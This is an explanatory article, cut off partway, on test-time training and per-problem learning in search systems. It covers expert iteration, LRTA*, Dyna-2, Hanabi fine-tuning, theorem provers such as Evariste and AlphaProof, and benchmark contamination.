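# Test-time training and per-problem reinforcement learning in reasoning systems

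## Search, heuristics and model weights

Test-time training changes a machine-learning model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, while the model is working on a particular problem. Test time is the period after ordinary training, when a system has a particular problem to solve. Most models in use are frozen, meaning that their weights no longer change once the developer has trained them, even when they reason at length about a question. Per-problem learning is a broader term for any method that learns from a given problem, or from variants of it, in order to solve it. A variant is a problem derived from the target problem, such as a special case or a lemma.

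*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind that can practise on variants of a hard theorem before returning to the theorem itself. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, which trains a language model on its own attempts at a single open problem, such as making GPU code run faster, without using variants. Such training takes more compute per attempt than querying a frozen model again, so the natural comparison is with a frozen model that spends the same compute budget entirely on search.

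### Problems, checkers and rewards

A problem consists of a space of candidate answers and an objective that scores them. In the graphics-processor task, a candidate is a piece of code and the objective is one divided by its running time. In the mathematical tasks that Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose, a candidate is a concrete object, such as a step function, that certifies a bound on some constant. For a theorem, the candidates are all the proofs one could write down, nearly all of them wrong, and the objective is whether the proof is valid.

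A checker is a program that tests or scores a proposed answer. For example, Lean, the proof assistant that AlphaProof works with, accepts a formal proof only if every logical step is valid. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a checker that scores complete C++ programs written to solve a puzzle about packing irregular pieces. It compiles each program, runs it on 70 test cases and returns a score from 0 to 100 for how densely the program packed the pieces.

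A reward is the number a learning system receives for an attempt. It can be pass or fail, or a graded score such as inverse running time, and it can differ from the objective. For example, AlphaProof receives −1 for every proof step, so shorter proofs score higher, though whoever posed the theorem may only care that a proof exists.

Open problems are also unusual in machine learning because success takes only one good answer, whereas a chess program, for example, has to play well on average. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as any candidate whose reward beats that of the best known solution. Thousands of worthless attempts do no harm beyond the compute they use.

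### Why search needs heuristics

Search is any procedure that generates candidates and evaluates them in the hope of finding a good one. The simplest version is best-of-N, which draws N independent attempts from a frozen model and keeps the best. For example, it might generate 1,000 versions of a program, time them all, and keep the fastest. Other searches build an answer step by step. A theorem prover, for instance, tries one proof step, checks what remains to be shown, and tries another. The possible continuations form a tree that grows very quickly.

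Suppose a proof takes 10 steps, with 30 options at each step. There are then 30¹⁰, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁴, possible paths, and a machine that checks a million complete paths a second would need almost 19 years to check them all. If some guide narrows each step to 3 options, only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths remain, and the same machine can check them in about 0.06 seconds.

Such a guide is called a heuristic, which is anything used to choose which options a search tries first or to estimate how promising a position is. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination is a heuristic, since roads that shorten it are usually worth trying first. People wrote that heuristic by hand, but the systems discussed here mostly learn theirs. Two learned heuristics appear often.

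- A policy proposes the next step. AlphaProof's neural network takes in the state of an unfinished proof and puts out a list of Lean commands (called tactics) that look worth trying.
- A value function estimates how well a position will turn out. The same AlphaProof network also puts out an estimate of how many steps the longest remaining branch of the proof will need.

In the example above, the policy narrowed the options at each step from 30 to 3. A value function can reduce the search further. After five steps there are 3⁵ = 243 positions. If the search uses the value function to score them all and extends only the 10 most promising, it has 2,430 complete paths to check instead of 59,049.

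Narrowing the search this way works only if the policy keeps the right options. If exactly one ten-step path leads to a proof, and the policy keeps the right option at each step 90% of the time, the path survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 99% a step, the probability is about 90%. A policy that is slightly but systematically wrong can make a problem unsolvable however much compute the search uses, so practical systems tend to treat the policy as a ranking and allow the search to consider more options. AlphaProof, for example, samples extra tactics at critical points in the tree.

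Results from AlphaProof's main training, before any per-problem learning, show how much a good guide improves search. Hubert and colleagues tested successive versions of the network on historical problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The final version solved about 30% of them with only 300 search simulations (each roughly one trip down the tree), and earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. The comparison does not show how much the policy and the value function each contributed, because one network supplies both and training improved them together.

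The tree is harder to see with a language model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat a whole answer, reasoning and code together, as a single step. Their policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every text it could produce. But the model writes that text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary of many thousands, so a program of a few hundred tokens involves far more branching than the proof with 30 options a step. Almost all of the narrowing happens inside the model, before a checker tests any answer.

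### How a model's weights change

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights, and large language models have many times more. AlphaProof's developers first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on about 300,000 examples from human-written proofs, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a person chose there. This fine-tuning is learning by imitation, which requires someone to supply the right answers.

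Reinforcement learning needs only a reward. The system makes several attempts, the checker scores them, and an update to the weights makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO, a common method that compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. If four attempts at a problem earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all four attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Per-problem systems are meant to solve problems that the model cannot yet solve, so much of their design aims to avoid this outcome, with easier variants of the problem in some cases and graded scores in others.

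LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources than updating every weight of a large model. It trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. A model stores most of its weights in rectangular tables called matrices. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, and trains only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32 (the shorter dimension of B and A), the two thin matrices together contain 262,144, or about 1.6% as many. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use LoRA at rank 32 on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, and report that a typical run costs around $500. Removing the add-on restores the general-purpose model, which is useful if training has made the model good at one problem and worse at others.

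### Three places to keep what an attempt has taught

Suppose a system is trying to speed up a piece of code, and its fortieth attempt runs much faster than the rest because of a memory trick. The system has three places to keep that gain for its next attempt.

A system that finds a useful memory trick in one attempt can keep it in the record of attempts, in the prompt, or in the model's weights. In the first case, the search program stores the code with its running time, and a selection rule later picks it as a starting point for new attempts. In the second, the system writes a note about the trick and adds it to later prompts. In the third, an update to the weights makes the model more likely to write code with this trick, even when the prompt mentions neither the trick nor the earlier attempt.

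TTT-Discover combines a buffer of past attempts, a prompt built partly from that buffer, and weights that change after each batch of attempts. Without the weight updates, it would be close to evolutionary search, which repeatedly prompts a frozen model with its earlier good attempts so that it can improve them. Best-of-N is simpler still, because no attempt affects the next and the record of attempts is used only to pick the best one at the end.

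Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, set two of the options side by side. Write θ for the weights, M for a memory in the form of text, D for the scored attempts and t for the step of the search. The two ways of adapting are then:

- Weight adaptation: θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, Dₜ), where U is an update by reinforcement learning.
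- Memory adaptation: Mₜ₊₁ = V(Mₜ, Dₜ), where V is a rewriting of the notes, and θₜ = θ₀ throughout.

Both use the same archive of attempts and the same rule for choosing which attempt to build on. In their system, the frozen model writes the notes, which include practical advice on avoiding errors and ideas that raised the score. These notes are external memory, meaning text that a system writes during the search and rereads later, with its weights unchanged. *Sensi* (2026) describes a game-learning agent that stores such knowledge in a database and adds it to the model's input at every turn. The knowledge can therefore outlast a single context window. Letting a frozen model reason for longer has no such lasting effect, because the reasoning is lost when the attempt ends unless something saves it.

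Knowledge stored as text is available at the next attempt without training, but Mirtaheri and colleagues point out that a model can take in only a limited amount of text, that different experiences compete for this space, and that longer inputs take more compute to process. Knowledge stored in weights takes up no input space, but updating weights is slow and compute-intensive, and an update that helps with one task can hurt another. Training a temporary LoRA add-on on a document moves its knowledge into weights, so the model no longer needs the document in its input. According to *Latent Context Compilation* (2026), this often damages the model's general ability to follow instructions and makes switching between documents inefficient.

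A system can also train one model and keep another frozen. Jiang and colleagues train a small model, with 8 or 14 billion weights, to suggest what to change in a program, while a much larger frozen model writes the code, so the system learns only which changes to suggest.

### The orthogonality thesis and the worry about heuristics

Where a search gets its heuristics also matters to a dispute in the philosophy of AI. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which need not include wisdom or decency. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to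 be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom adds in a note that a combination may be logically possible but hard to produce in practice.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong gives one argument for the orthogonality thesis using an agent that plans to maximise a separate utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. The builder could replace this function without changing how the agent plans, and he writes that the thesis would be trivially true for agents of this design. His extreme case is AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a reward-seeking agent, which works with any reward signal. AIXI is incomputable and its computable relatives need enormous computing power, so Armstrong argues separately for agents that could physically exist. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky states a strong form of the claim, that an agent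 pursuing a goal faces no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it.

An objective-agnostic search, which takes its objective as an input, would be too slow if it tried all 30 options at every step. It needs heuristics, and good heuristics tend to fit the objective on which the system learned them. Beren Millidge's essay *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that policies and value functions learned for one reward function may be very bad under another, and that designers accept this because full planning at every step takes too much computation. (Millidge is discussing agents that can switch goals while running, and does not dispute that one could build some agent for any given goal.) The proposed reply is that a system can learn new heuristics for each objective, with only the learning procedure staying the same. Per-problem learning is the closest thing to a working example of that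 procedure. It remains unclear whether a system that learns while it acts is still a fixed searcher that can be pointed at any objective, or is instead a maker of new heuristics for each one.

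## Learning from one's own search: expert iteration and its predecessors

A program can train its heuristics on the evidence its search produces about which options work. The best-known programs of this kind play board games and do nearly all of their learning before a match begins. Programs that learn while solving a single problem are older. Richard Korf published one in 1990 that can be written in about a dozen lines of pseudocode.

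### The expert iteration loop

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced the name expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The method uses a tree search to find good moves in particular positions and a neural network to generalise from those positions to similar ones. Each round has four steps.

1. The program runs a tree search from some position, and the current policy determines which moves the search tries first.
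2. The search returns a choice of move. This is usually better than the policy's own first choice, because the search has looked at what each move leads to.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the policy gives more probability to the search's choice.
4. The next search uses the improved policy. It wastes fewer simulations on bad moves, so its choices improve as well, and the loop repeats.

The tree search is the "expert" and the network is the apprentice. In board games the search is normally Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up its tree through many simulations. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go with a loop of this kind, picks the move a at each position s that has the highest value of

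Q(s,a) + c · π(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + n(s,a)).

Here Q is the average result of simulations that tried the move, π is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total for all moves at that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and nine simulations have passed through a position. Eight tried move A, which has a policy probability of 0.5 and an average result of 0.4. One tried move B, which has a probability of 0.3 and a result of 0.5. A then scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 3/9 = 0.57 and B scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.95, so the tenth simulation tries B. The policy has the most influence early on, and the average results matter more as the number of visits grows.

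Training then needs a loss, a number that measures the network's error and that the weight updates reduce. Suppose the search has run 100 simulations and visited move A 20 times, move B 70 times and move C 10 times, while the policy had given them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Anthony and his co-authors considered two losses for the policy.

- Chosen-action targets use only the search's favourite move a*, and the loss is −log π(a*|s). In the example it is −ln 0.3, or 1.20.
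- Tree-policy targets use all the visit counts, and the loss is −Σₐ [n(s,a)/N(s)] · log π(a|s). In the example it is 1.14, and it reaches its minimum of 0.80 when the policy's probabilities match the visit shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

Tree-policy targets preserve near-ties between moves. If the search visits two moves 48 and 47 times, a loss based only on the most-visited move treats the other as simply wrong.

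The value function learns from game outcomes. With z = 1 for a win and z = 0 for a loss, its loss is −z log V(s) − (1−z) log(1−V(s)), where V(s) is the estimated chance of winning from s. If the program loses the game, an estimate of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.92, and an estimate of 0.9 gives 2.30. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came before AlphaZero, uses a squared error instead. Its whole loss is (z − v)² − Σₐ p(a) log π(a|s) + c‖θ‖², where z is now +1 or −1, v is the value estimate, p(a) is the share of search visits given to move a, and the last term keeps the weights θ small.

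Anthony and colleagues tested expert iteration on Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. It trained a better network than REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning that makes every move of a won game more probable and every move of a lost game less probable. REINFORCE therefore discourages good moves in lost games, whereas the tree search in expert iteration provides a separate target for each position. The final program, using search, also beat MoHex 1.0, a strong existing Hex program.

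Search remains useful even when the policy is very well trained. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* that AlphaZero plays below top human level without its tree search. The loop also has a weakness, because the network can imitate only what the search finds. If the policy gives a strong move so little probability that the search never visits it, training will lower that probability further.

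These networks learn to play Hex or Go in general. They are frozen during a match, so they learn nothing then about the particular position on the board. The loop doesn't require them to be frozen, however, and some much older programs learned during play.

### LRTA*, which learns while it travels

Korf's algorithm, learning real-time A* (LRTA*), moves an agent across a map towards a goal when there is no time to plan the whole route in advance. The agent has a heuristic h(s), an estimate of the remaining cost from place s, and can look only at the neighbouring places before each move.

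The obvious strategy is to go to whichever neighbour has the lowest total of step cost plus h. In a university lecture on the algorithm, Shimbo (2019), in *Online (Real-time) Heuristic Search*, shows that an agent using this strategy can go back and forth between the same places forever. LRTA* avoids this by correcting h along the way. Before the agent leaves s, the algorithm sets

h(s) ← max{ h(s), min over neighbours s′ of [c(s,s′) + h(s′)] },

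where c(s,s′) is the cost of the step. The agent then moves to the neighbour that gave the minimum. If even the best neighbour looks three steps from the goal, then s must be at least four steps away, and a lower estimate for s has to be wrong. (Shimbo's version leaves out the comparison with the old h(s), which makes no difference in the example below.)

In a small example map, every step has length 1. The agent starts at S, which has two neighbours, A and a dead end D. It can move from A to B and from B to the goal G. The initial estimates of the distance to the goal are h(S) = 2, h(D) = 1, h(A) = 2, h(B) = 1 and h(G) = 0, so D looks closer to the goal than A does.

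| Move | Agent is at | Step cost plus h for each neighbour | Update | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | D: 1+1 = 2; A: 1+2 = 3 | h(S) stays 2 | D |
| 2 | D | S: 1+2 = 3 | h(D) rises from 1 to 3 | S |
| 3 | S | D: 1+3 = 4; A: 1+2 = 3 | h(S) rises from 2 to 3 | A |
| 4 | A | S: 1+3 = 4; B: 1+1 = 2 | h(A) stays 2 | B |
| 5 | B | A: 1+2 = 3; G: 1+0 = 1 | h(B) stays 1 | G |

The first run takes five moves. If the agent starts again from S and keeps its corrected estimates, D now scores 4 and A scores 3, so it goes straight to A and reaches the goal in three moves, the shortest route. Without the updates, it would have moved back and forth between S and D indefinitely. The estimate for D is still below the true distance of 4, but it is high enough that the agent avoids D.

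Shimbo proves that LRTA* always reaches the goal if the map is finite, the goal is reachable from everywhere, and the initial estimates are never too high. The proof tracks the total of h over every place except the one where the agent is standing. Each move raises this total by exactly the cost of the move. In the example, the total starts at 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 4 and reaches 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 after five moves. The updates never raise an estimate above the true distance, so the total cannot exceed the sum of all the true distances, which is 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 10. The agent therefore cannot make more than ten moves.

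By a similar argument, the total number of wasted moves (those beyond the shortest route) over repeated runs can't exceed the total amount by which the estimates can still rise. The five initial estimates add up to 6 and the true distances to 10, so the agent can waste at most four moves, however many times it makes the trip. It wasted two of those on the first run.

This is a very pure form of per-problem learning, with a guarantee that none of the neural systems can match. However, the estimates are stored in a table with one entry per place, so discovering that D is a dead end doesn't help identify a similar dead end elsewhere on the map. A later version, LSS-LRTA*, described in *Achieving Goals Quickly Using Real-time Search*, searches further ahead before each commitment and then updates every place that the search expanded. It fills in the table faster but still keeps a separate entry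 for each place. The finished table is also a heuristic only for reaching G, although the update rule would work for any goal.

### A permanent memory and a temporary one

Go has far too many positions for a table. Silver, Sutton and Müller (2008), in *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories*, dealt with this by learning about patterns of stones instead of whole positions. Their architecture, Dyna-2, keeps two sets of weights. The permanent memory θ holds general knowledge of Go. The transient memory θ̄ holds a local correction for the current game, and the program resets it to zero when a new game starts.

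The estimated chance of winning after a move is σ(φ·θ + φ̄·θ̄), where φ and φ̄ list the patterns on the board and σ(x) = 1/(1+e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Both lists cover every arrangement of stones in squares of up to 3×3 points. On a 9×9 board there are nearly a million such patterns, about 200 of which are present at any one time.

The program built its permanent memory beforehand from 100,000 games against itself. It builds its transient memory by simulating games from the current position to the end, at almost 2,000 a second on the hardware of the time. After each simulated move, it compares its new estimate of the outcome with the previous one and adjusts the weights of the patterns involved to reduce the difference. This is temporal-difference learning, and it resembles how LRTA* corrects the estimate for one place from the estimate for the next.

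An example from the paper is a shape that Go players call the empty triangle. It is normally bad, and the permanent memory learns to give it a low value. In some positions it is the right move, and simulations from such a position train the transient memory to raise its value there. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the permanent memory gives a move a total of −1, which corresponds to a 27% chance of winning. If the transient memory adds 1.5, the total becomes 0.5 and the estimate rises to 62%. The permanent memory's low value for empty triangles stays unchanged for the next game.

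Silver and colleagues tested the program against GnuGo, a standard opponent for Go programs. It won 5% of its games with only the permanent memory. It did slightly better than UCT, the leading form of Monte Carlo tree search at the time, with only the transient memory, and much better than UCT with both. They attribute this to UCT treating every position separately. If White threatens to cut Black's stones apart in one corner, UCT has to work out the reply again whenever something changes elsewhere on the board. The transient memory learns the reply once and applies it wherever the pattern turns up.

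Combined with a conventional look-ahead search, the program reached a rating of 2130 on an online Go server, higher than any handcrafted or traditional search program there. Programs built on extensions of UCT were stronger and had already reached master level on the 9×9 board. In a follow-up, Silver, Sutton and Müller (2012) again beat Monte Carlo tree search using the same number of simulations and no search tree, but their opponent was a plain version without the usual enhancements. So in 2008 learning during play could compete with building a tree, at least on a 9×9 board, but the result depended a good deal on which tree search it was compared with.

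### Heuristics for one planning task

Automated planning has the same problem as Go, and a similar split between general and local knowledge. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and researchers usually train its heuristic on instances that another program has already solved. In *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023) did this for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, using 20,000 training puzzles with three boxes each. With their best heuristic, the standard search algorithm A* solved 99% of new three-box puzzles, 80% of those with five boxes and 55% of those with seven. The heuristic became less effective on puzzles harder than those it was trained on, which is a large part of the case for learning on the instance itself.

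Chrestien and colleagues' main result is that a search goes straight to the goal, without expanding any state off the best path, exactly when the heuristic ranks the next state on that path above all the alternatives. Only the ranking matters, so the heuristic's values can be wrong and still guide the search correctly, as h(D) = 3 did in the LRTA* example. Most researchers instead train the heuristic to predict the remaining cost. Training for rank beat training for cost in most of the paper's comparisons, sometimes by a lot. In a set of elevator-scheduling problems, A* solved 91% of instances with the rank-trained heuristic and 36% with the cost-trained one.

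They also found that the right heuristic depends on the search algorithm as well as the problem. A* solved 37% of the largest mazes with a heuristic trained for a greedier algorithm, against 49% with one trained for A*. Their other finding was that computing a perfect ranking for an instance is as hard as solving the instance, because either one gives you the other. Per-problem learning therefore still has to do the work of solving the problem, and the hope is that it takes less computation than searching blindly.

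Some planners tailor the heuristic to each instance. A potential heuristic, for example, assigns a number to each fact that can hold in a state and adds up the numbers for the facts that do. The planner chooses these numbers for each instance by linear programming, under constraints that stop the heuristic from overestimating. This requires only the task description and no solved examples.

*Learning Heuristic Functions for Large State Spaces* (Jabbari Arfaee, Zilles and Holte, 2011) describes a method much closer to expert iteration. The program starts with a weak heuristic and a collection of unsolved instances. It solves the ones it can, trains a stronger heuristic on those solutions, and uses it to retry the rest. If the weak heuristic cannot solve any of them, the program makes easier instances by taking random steps backwards from the goal. A state five steps from the goal is easy to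 solve, and a heuristic trained on many such states lets the program solve states somewhat further out, so getting a first success on the original instances depends on choosing the right sequence of easier ones.

*Constructions in Combinatorics via Neural Networks* (Wagner, 2021) uses imitation without tree search to look for counterexamples to conjectures in combinatorics. It trains a new network from scratch for each conjecture and uses it only for that conjecture. The network builds a candidate piece by piece, for instance by deciding whether to include each possible edge of a graph. A program scores each finished candidate by how close it comes to being a counterexample, and the network then trains on the best-scoring candidates of the batch. Selecting the best of many attempts replaces the tree search used in Hex.

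### Fine-tuning a policy in place of a tree search

In 2021, Fickinger and colleagues tried the idea behind Dyna-2 with deep networks. They took a policy they had already trained, called the blueprint, and fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning before a move, with no search tree. Their main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's cards but their own and the team can give only a limited number of hints. A perfect score is 25.

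Before each move, the program copies the blueprint and simulates play from the current point, filling in the hidden cards with possibilities that fit what the player has seen. It trains the copy to do well over the next few moves, using the blueprint's value estimate in place of simulating the rest of the game. Training takes 5,000 or 10,000 steps, depending on the version. The program then simulates 10,000 continuations to compare the copy with the blueprint, and uses the copy only if it does better by a set margin. The next search starts again from the blueprint, much as Dyna-2 clears its transient memory.

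The method was designed to plan for both players at once, because an unusual move sometimes pays off only if the partner responds with an unusual move too. A tree search that looked for such pairs in Hanabi would have to consider about 20²⁰ joint policies, or roughly 10²⁶. The best existing search for Hanabi, SPARTA, therefore looks only one move ahead. Fickinger and colleagues compared the two methods in the normal game and in a harder version with two hint tokens instead of eight. Each entry in the table below gives the average score over 2,000 games, with the percentage of perfect games in brackets.

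| Version | Blueprint alone | SPARTA, one player searches | SPARTA, both search | Fine-tuning, one player | Fine-tuning, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hints | 24.23 (63.20) | 24.57 (73.90) | 24.61 (75.46) | 24.59 (75.05) | 24.62 (75.93) |
| 2 hints | 22.99 (17.50) | 23.60 (25.85) | 23.67 (26.87) | 23.61 (27.85) | 23.76 (31.01) |

In the normal game the methods perform about equally well, probably because the blueprint already plays so well. With two hints, joint fine-tuning wins about four more games in a hundred than joint SPARTA, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Fickinger and colleagues set joint SPARTA to use about as much time per game as joint fine-tuning, so the comparison is reasonably fair in that respect.

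For the simpler task of choosing one player's next move, SPARTA takes 4 seconds per move, while fine-tuning takes 69 seconds on more hardware. Looking three moves ahead raises the fine-tuning time only to 88 seconds but is infeasible for SPARTA. This suggests that learning during play is worthwhile only when a problem is too large for tree search.

The gap was larger in the video game Ms. Pacman, where fine-tuning scored 8,080 with an average of 621 simulated steps per move, while Monte Carlo tree search scored 5,820 with 4,489. Fickinger and colleagues also took a blueprint from early in its training, which scored 1,880, and compared two ways of using another 800,000 simulated steps. Ordinary training on the whole game raised the score to 1,920, while fine-tuning at the points the game had actually reached raised it to 5,510. A weak model can therefore gain a lot from practice on its current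 situation, but fine-tuning has to be repeated each time, whereas ordinary training produces a policy that can play later games without further simulation.

Other attempts had gone less well. In 2019, Anthony and other colleagues fine-tuned a policy during play in Hex, and it did worse than Monte Carlo tree search. In a separate study of continuous control tasks, such as moving simulated robots, fine-tuning nearly matched tree search. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the Hex result may come from a simpler training algorithm, but they did not test this. Hex also has no chance or hidden information, and tree search works best in such games. Fickinger and colleagues also acknowledge that fine-tuning starts from the blueprint and may never move far enough from it to find a radically different strategy.

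### Theorem provers that train on their own proofs

Expert iteration suits theorem proving because a proof assistant can check every proof the search finds, and those that pass become training data. Polu and colleagues (2022) applied it to a language model called GPT-f. They trained the model on known proofs, let it attempt further statements, some of which came without proofs, and then trained it again on the proofs it found.

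Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, changed both the search and the timing of the training. A tactic in a proof can split a goal into several subgoals, all of which must be proved. Their search therefore explores all of a tactic's subgoals together and scores the goal by multiplying their estimated chances of being proved. If a tactic leaves one subgoal that is already proved and two others with chances of 0.1 and 0.4, the goal scores 1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Expert iteration alternates between long rounds of search and training, but their system, Evariste, does both continuously, and the machines that search for proofs fetch new weights every five minutes.

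They also used three sets of problems to compare a model that learns from its searches with a frozen model that makes the same number of attempts.

On a collection of identities from mathematics books, such as trigonometric formulas, Evariste proved 91.3%, including one identity that took 117 steps, while the frozen model never got beyond 36% after a similar number of attempts. Evariste's initial training had covered only synthetic formulas from a random generator, so it had to adapt to a new kind of problem, and it did so by learning from its own successful proofs. The gap was smaller on theorems from Metamath, a library of formal mathematics. In a scaled-down experiment there, the frozen model levelled off at 66%, while the learning model had passed 74% after seven days and was still improving. There was no such comparison on the third set, competition problems in Lean. On the identities,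 fetching new weights every hour or every six hours gave worse results than fetching them every five minutes. Each of these figures comes from a single run, because repeating the runs would have been too expensive, but the gap on the identities is too wide for luck to be a likely explanation.

The choice of which search data to learn from strongly affected results. In AlphaZero, the policy learns to imitate the search's visit counts. When Lample and colleagues tried this on Metamath, the model proved 51.6% of the theorems in their validation set, compared with 68.6% when they trained it only on the shortest proof found for each theorem. Most of the tactics in a failed proof search lead nowhere, whereas every position in a board game has a best move to imitate. Removing the value function cut the share of identities proved from 78.1% to 65.6%. Training it to treat every unproved goal as hopeless,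 although some may be provable, cut the share to 63.1%.

### Training on the benchmark's own statements

One complication is that Evariste had trained on the statements of many of the theorems it was then scored on. It never saw their proofs, but it attempted the theorems repeatedly and learned from the attempts that worked. Lample and colleagues disclose this and call it the transductive setup, which measures how many of a given collection of unproved statements the system can learn to prove.

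On miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems written in formal languages, one version of Evariste proved 47.5% of the validation problems and 40.6% of the test problems after training for seven days on a separate collection of practice statements. Another version trained on the statements of the validation problems themselves. It proved 58.6% of those problems at some point during training, but only 41.0% of the test problems. Some of the rise from 47.5% to 58.6% comes from counting any success over the whole of training, but on Metamath, where both ways of counting are available, they differ by less than two points. Most of the gain therefore seems to be real learning about the validation problems, and almost none of it carried over to the test problems.

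Whether this is a flaw depends on how the score is used. The proofs are genuine, because the checker accepted them. But 58.6% is a badly misleading estimate of the chance that the system will prove a new problem of the same kind.

The problem is worse when nobody is sure whether the overlap exists. In August 2024, Jason Rute raised this concern about DeepSeek-Prover, another prover that used reinforcement learning, on a forum for Lean users (Rute 2024, *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*). He pointed out that the developers had collected their training problems from the web, and that the collection might well contain all of miniF2F in ordinary language. If so, the system would have attempted each test problem many times during training, and its score would partly measure that practice. Rute added that this might be too cynical and that someone would have to check the details.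 The discussion did not settle whether his suspicion was right, but Evariste's results show that such practice can raise a score by around ten percentage points.

Rute had a more favourable view of the same practice when the aim is to prove one particular theorem. Independent attempts share nothing, and a tree search shares only the opening steps of a proof, so the system must work through similar subgoals on different branches separately. With reinforcement learning, it can apply what worked on one branch to another. He expected this to be worth the extra compute once a system spends hours or days on a single problem. He was commenting in July 2024 on AlphaProof, which had just used reinforcement learning in this way, with variants of competition problems. He knew of only one earlier paper, on a system called TacticZero, that had used it to prove a single theorem. A system like AlphaProof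 proves a theorem by practising on it repeatedly, so the compute used for practice is part of the compute used for the proof.

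## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning on variants of one theorem

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024, after the system had proved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The full method appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof's main training uses tens of millions of practice statements to produce a general theorem prover. If that prover fails on a particular theorem, test-time RL trains a copy of it on variants of the theorem, using nearly the same method as the main training.

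### The general prover

AlphaProof looks for proofs by tree search, guided by its 3-billion-weight network. The network generates six tactics at each new position. Lean runs them, and the search drops any that fail and merges any that lead to the same position. The search then favours positions that seem close to a finished proof. A position that the network estimates is T steps from the end scores 0.99^(T−1), so the score is 1 with one step left, 0.91 with ten and 0.37 with a hundred.

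When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, AlphaProof concentrates on the one that looks hardest, because work on the easy ones is wasted if the hard one cannot be proved.

The network samples tactics in batches of six. After n batches at a position, it samples another when n ≤ 0.01 × N^0.6, where N is the number of times the search has visited that position. The second batch therefore requires about 2,150 visits, so a search of a few hundred simulations never tries more than six tactics at any position. A longer search can try more, but they all come from the same policy.

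Main training needs a large supply of theorems to practise on. A Go program can start every game from the same empty board, but a prover that starts from one theorem learns about only that theorem, and people have written relatively few problems in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate ordinary mathematical problems into Lean, which turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. Many translations are wrong, but they can still be useful for practice because each is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

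The translation used about 100,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one day of computing on one of Google's AI chips. The reinforcement learning that followed used about 80,000 more.

### Making the variants

Problem 1 of the 2024 IMO is a good example of why variants might help. It asks for every real number α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers. The following variants are worked illustrations, written for this example and not output from AlphaProof.

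- **α is an integer.** The sum is then αn(n+1)/2. For n = 2 it equals 3α, which is a multiple of 2 only if α is even.
- **α lies between 0 and 1.** Take the first n for which nα is at least 1. Every earlier term is 0 and the last term is 1, so the sum is 1. This is not a multiple of n, because n is at least 2.
- **α lies between −1 and 0.** Take the first n for which nα is below −1. The earlier terms are all −1 and the last is −2, so the sum is −(n+1), which is not a multiple of n either.
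- **α and α + 2 either both work or both fail.** Adding 2 to α adds n(n+1) to the sum, and that is always a multiple of n.

The last variant lets a prover shift any α into the range from −1 to 1, and the other three cover every α in that range. Together, the four variants prove the theorem, although each takes only a line or two.

Rute relayed at the time that Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind gave similar examples in a 2024 podcast, saying the system might try a statement for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some bound.

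Nothing tells AlphaProof in advance which variants will be useful, so it makes a great many of them.

1. A Gemini model receives the target theorem in Lean, along with examples from a collection of 791 pairs, each consisting of a problem and a variant of it. The examples illustrate ways of changing a problem, such as simplifying it, generalising it, proposing a lemma or finding an analogy.
2. The model writes new variants. Some stand alone, and others come in sets, such as the successive steps of an imagined proof.
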